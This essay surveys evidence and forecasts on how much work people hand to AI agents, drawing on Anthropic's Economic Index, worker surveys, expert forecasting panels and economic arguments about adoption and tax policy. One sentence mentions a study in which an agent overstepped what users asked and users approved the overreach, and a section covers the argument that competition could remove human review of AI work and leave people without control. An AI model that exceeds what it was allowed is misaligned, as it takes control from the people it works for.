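For its Economic Index, Anthropic has Claude sort anonymised conversations into five types. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document. In a feedback loop, the user also responds to the result, for example by asking Claude to make an edited email more casual. Anthropic calls these two types automation. The other three are task iteration (the user and Claude improve a piece of work), learning (the user asks for explanations) and validation (Claude checks the user's work). Anthropic calls these augmentation, but the label describes only how people interact with Claude, not how well they perform.

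In February 2026, automation made up 44% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, and augmentation 53%, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). Three months earlier, the shares were 45% and 52%. Delegation in chats had grown before that, with the share of directive conversations rising from 27% to 39% by September 2025, according to Anthropic.

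Companies often use Claude through its application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. In 2025 Anthropic found that 77% of business use through the API was automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. The gap is to be expected, because nobody is there to discuss each answer when a program sends Claude a thousand complaints to sort. In the index's March edition, Anthropic (2026) reports a sharp fall in the API's automation share. But coding agents had become a large part of the traffic, and they split a job into many small requests that the index counts as separate tasks. The fall may therefore be a poor measure of how much companies delegated. Coding work was also moving from collaborative chats to the API, so the steady share on Claude.ai could hide an overall rise in delegation.

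For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) measured how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in the chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when asking for the same kind of output. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

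Claude Code sessions use the strongest models more often than chat sessions do, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when both products ran on Sonnet. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. However, people choose their product, and someone who opens a coding agent to write a blog post may be unusually willing to delegate. Giving the agent to randomly chosen chat users would show how much difference the product itself makes.

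Experience doesn't always lead to more delegation. Experienced Claude Code users approved more actions automatically. But on Claude.ai, people who had signed up at least six months earlier handed over whole tasks less often than newer users and revised work with Claude more often. Their conversations were three to five percentage points more likely to succeed, by Claude's own assessment. They may have learned that working together gets better results, or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

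### Many users, few tasks

Surveys of workers show that AI use is common but limited to parts of their jobs. Bick, Blandin and colleagues measured AI use by occupation and by task in *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (2026). In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the same name (2026). But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them.

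Estimates of how many workers use AI vary between surveys. Margondai and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey from late 2025 in which 21% of US workers said at least some of their work was done with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. Yet Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) had already found that 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in a given week. Someone who asks a chatbot a single work question that week might well answer yes to the second survey and no to the first.

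Gallup asked frequent AI users how it had changed their working day. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that they spent less time searching and writing, but that most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort. People who had handed over whole projects would probably have noticed a larger change.

### What people would hand over

Researchers at Stanford University asked 1,500 US workers how much human involvement they wanted in tasks from their own occupations. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) uses a five-step scale:

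| Step | Division of work |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI does the whole task alone |
| H2 | The AI needs a little human input |
| H3 | The person and the AI are equal partners |
| H4 | The AI needs human input to complete the task |
| H5 | The AI needs a person involved throughout |

The workers rated 844 tasks from 104 occupations. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) note in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* that the workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. On nearly half of the tasks, the workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered technically necessary. The scale's wording may have influenced them, because it described equal partners as outperforming the worker or the AI alone.

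Wheeler and colleagues then surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026 about tasks in everyday life as well as work. Each participant rated nine tasks, each from a different area of life, such as travel, health or personal finance. For each task, they imagined an AI that could do all of it and said how much of the task they would want it to do. Participants wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of answers, a lot of it in 26%, a moderate amount in 26%, a little in 18% and none in 16%. All participants had used AI before and 62% had a positive attitude towards it, so the general public would probably want to delegate less.

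Participants wanted full automation most often for communication (25% of answers), compared with 11% for work tasks. They rejected AI altogether most often for mental health and emotional support (32%). By contrast, Pochampally's students, who had used a real agent, most wanted it to ask before sending an email. The two groups judged different tasks, but people may also be more willing to delegate to an imagined agent than to let a real one write to a professor.

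Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps some control, such as the final decision. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but get her approval before confirming any. The written answers support this conclusion only weakly. People asked the AI to carry out a task or produce the result itself in 48% of answers and asked for help or collaboration in 66%, but they explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override in only 9%. Participants didn't have to mention this right, so many more may have taken it for granted. A direct question about who should make the final decision would have settled whether they did.

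People who trusted the AI more also wanted it to do more, by about half a point for each point of trust on five-point scales. People also tended to want more automation if they had used AI for the same task before or expected to save money, and less if they feared a less fulfilling life. Privacy concerns made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for the other factors. If trust grows as AI improves, people may delegate more in the future than they now say they want to, though the survey can't show that trust causes the preference.

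Stated wishes are also a poor guide to how closely people will supervise. Salerno's participants asked to decide most cases themselves, then approved most of the overreach. Wheeler's participants may have been less keen on automation than their ratings suggest, since they offered a median of $5 a month to have a task automated, and nothing in 31% of cases. Employers may also decide for workers. The surveys are probably more useful for predicting which tasks people will hand over first, because a person who would let an agent book her flight but not comfort her has a stable reason for the difference.

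### A panel's forecast for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly asks experts for forecasts about AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 people from industry, academia and policy. FRI also questions members of the public and superforecasters, whose past predictions have been unusually accurate.

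One LEAP question asks what percentage of US work hours generative AI will assist. FRI will resolve it using a future round of the St. Louis Fed's survey or a similar study chosen by an expert panel, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*. The median expert predicted 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the public expected only 10% in 2030.

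The forecast for 2025 was too low. The St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* put the share at 4.1% in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025. It would reach about 16% in August 2030 if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points a year, or about 51% if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. The median expert's forecast of 18% is close to the first figure. Two measurements are too few to show which kind of growth is more likely, and the survey's early estimates were rough, with a range of 1 to 7% for late 2024.

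There is also a lot of uncertainty around the median. Murphy and colleagues find that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Traders in a small play-money prediction market that copied the work-hours question were similarly divided. They gave a chance of about 44% to a share below 20%, and a 20% chance to a result outside the listed ranges, which ended at 50%.

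So far, LEAP's experts have underestimated what AI can do. The median expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Superforecasters in an earlier FRI tournament underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading even more than other participants did, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

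The panel may be repeating the error with time horizons. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. But that May, METR already estimated Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at about four hours, so one more doubling would reach eight. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, that would happen around the end of 2026, provided METR has enough long tasks to measure it.

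Forecasters who are wrong about a benchmark may be more accurate about work. A new model can double a test score in a day, but an insurance company may need a year to approve it. The experts' forecast of work hours in 2025 was off by less than two percentage points, much less than their forecast for programming problems, though the error could grow by 2030.

### Assisted hours and delegated work

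Even an accurate forecast of assisted hours would not show how much work people delegate. The survey described in the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* asks workers how much they used generative AI in the previous week or month, so it measures the time people spent using AI, not the amount of work AI did.

Suppose a consultant works 40 hours a week. One week she spends ten hours writing a report with a chatbot, so AI assists 25% of her hours. The next week she delegates a similar report to an agent, spends two hours instructing it and reviewing the result, and uses the other eight to meet clients. AI now assists only 5% of her hours, although it does far more of the report. If many workers made this switch, the measured share of hours assisted by AI could fall while delegation rose. If her firm then let agents write reports with no employee involved, the remaining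 two hours would also disappear from the statistics.

LEAP's median is therefore compatible with very different amounts of delegated work. Suppose AI assists 18 of every 100 work hours in 2030, and people spend 44% of that time, or about eight hours, delegating (44% is the share of automation in Claude.ai conversations). Delegation will have changed little if each of those hours replaces only one hour of a person's work. But if each replaces five, as with the consultant, agents will do work that would have taken people about 40 hours.

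Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Once every employee in such a company used AI all day, the share of human working hours assisted by AI would reach 100% and could not show any further growth in delegation. It would be better to ask people how many of their finished tasks they specified at the start and looked at again only at the end.

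### Dates for an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts when full delegation will be possible in one occupation, programming. Its milestone is an automated coder, an AI system that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. The group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had a similar system arriving in early 2027. In December 2025 the group's new forecasting model gave dates about three years later than its previous one. By April 2026 the group had moved its forecasts earlier, to around 2028 for Kokotajlo and around 2030 for his colleague Eli Lifland.

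Such large revisions within a year suggest that the dates depend heavily on a few assumptions, including how fast time horizons double and how long a horizon an automated coder needs. These forecasts do not necessarily conflict with LEAP's. Computer and mathematical occupations make up only about 4% of US employment, so agents could take over all US programming without much effect on the national share of assisted hours. The forecasts would conflict only if automated coders quickly led to systems that could do most other work and employers adopted those systems just as quickly.

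Anthropic's economists also separate what AI can do from what employers adopt. Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* describes the economists' three scenarios for 2030, which they do not present as forecasts. In the middle scenario, AI can do about half of all knowledge-work tasks, most of them autonomously, but adoption is still incomplete. In the extreme one, AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself, which Anthropic thinks would probably require both self-improving AI and very rapid adoption. Anyone who predicts widespread delegation therefore has to explain why employers would adopt AI as well as why AI could do the work.

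### Whether competition removes the reviewer

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing it. Their argument about work has three premises: AI will become cheaper and better than people at most tasks, including making decisions; organisations that keep people involved will then be slower or more expensive than rivals that do not; and no institution will be able to restrain all the rivals at once. If all three hold, companies will delegate work to AI even where their managers, workers and customers would all prefer to keep people in charge.

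The second premise holds only under certain conditions. Suppose a firm saves an amount r by no longer having a person review a piece of AI work. Review prevents a harmful error in a share e of cases, each error does harm C, and the firm itself bears a share s of that harm. The firm gains by dropping the review if:

r > e × s × C

If reviewing an AI-written contract costs $30 and prevents a $2,000 error in four contracts out of 100, review prevents an average of $80 of harm per contract. A firm that bears all of that harm will keep its reviewer, and a rival in the same position that drops its reviewer will lose money. A firm that bears only a quarter of the harm will drop its reviewer, because it saves $30 per contract and loses $20. Competitors may then have to do the same to match its price.

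This suggests a reply to Kulveit and colleagues. Expensive mistakes put a firm at a competitive disadvantage, as slow work does, so competition removes human review only where someone else pays for the errors or where review catches very few. In the second case, dropping review may do little harm. If the AI improves until review prevents an error in only one contract out of 100, review saves $20 for every $30 it costs, even when the firm bears all the harm from errors.

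But the reply covers individual contracts, and Kulveit and colleagues are worried about the combined effect of delegation. They argue that governments and companies have served people partly because they needed people's labour, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplies most of these, that reason weakens, and holding individual firms liable for bad contracts will not restore it. Competing states may also be reluctant to set strict rules. This argument is hard to test now because no economy has delegated that much to AI.

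There is better evidence that reviewing agents' work is becoming more time-consuming. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees instead build tools to monitor the agents. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, while agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person. A rival whose agents did not have to wait could get much more out of them. However, the study does not show that competition forced anyone to stop reading agents' output, and Anthropic's work is unusually well suited to agents.

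### Why institutions may slow it down

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect a much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a capability, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. To adopt AI, organisations have to change their procedures, training and rules, which takes longest where errors are dangerous. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of replacing steam engines with electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that delegation will lag well behind capability, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI.

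Recent evidence supports the premise about reorganisation. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI, which takes longer than buying a subscription. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. The interviews leave out firms that have not adopted AI.

Delegation to AI may spread faster than electric motors did, though. Companies already own the computers that AI runs on, and Bick, Blandin and Deming found that workers adopted generative AI as fast as they had adopted the personal computer. A software company can also change how much its customers delegate by changing a setting, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that fast adoption has so far been shallow, as the St. Louis Fed's figures show. But the slow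 reorganisation of old firms matters less if new firms, which have no old procedures to redesign, can replace them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output much more in new code repositories than in old ones.

Liability can also favor delegating to AI. In the contract example, it is a reason to keep the reviewer only while she prevents enough harm. If an AI reading scans alone became clearly safer than a doctor with AI, a hospital might face lawsuits for letting the doctor overrule it. Fear of errors slows delegation while nobody knows whether AI alone makes fewer of them, but could speed it up if AI alone proves safer.

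### Whether policy can favor joint work

Some economists argue that how much work people delegate will depend on incentives and policy, not only on technology. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argues that developers, managers and governments have too many incentives to build machines that imitate and replace workers, and too few to build machines that let people do new things. Workers who are easy to replace lose bargaining power. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose changes to taxes, more say for workers, and public funding for AI that makes workers more valuable.

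Taxes can make an AI agent cheaper for a firm than a person who does equally good work. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more in the 2010s, but equipment and software at about 5%. If a person and an agent each cost $100 before tax, then at those rates the person costs the firm about $125 and the agent about $105, so the person would have to be 19% more productive to keep the job. Equal rates would remove this advantage, but the firm would still save money by using an agent that cost $10 before tax.

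The argument also assumes that joint work is worth favoring. Vaccaro's reviews of experiments are evidence against this for existing tasks. Brynjolfsson's best reply is that such experiments hold the task fixed, whereas the largest gains from earlier technologies came from work nobody had done before. Usage data are consistent with this, but do not prove it. Claude wrote more per turn in tasks from better-paid occupations than in tasks from low-paid ones, and its users took about one and a half times as many turns. So far, people have stayed involved in the more valuable work even as the AI produced more of it.

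It is hard for a government to encourage joint work over delegation, because people can use the same model for both. A tax official cannot tell from a company's Claude subscription whether its staff revise drafts with the model or no longer read them, and users can switch between the two within a session. Rules about who must take part in a decision, such as Germany's requirement that two radiologists read each mammogram, are easier to enforce, but they can require people to keep doing much of the work that AI would save.
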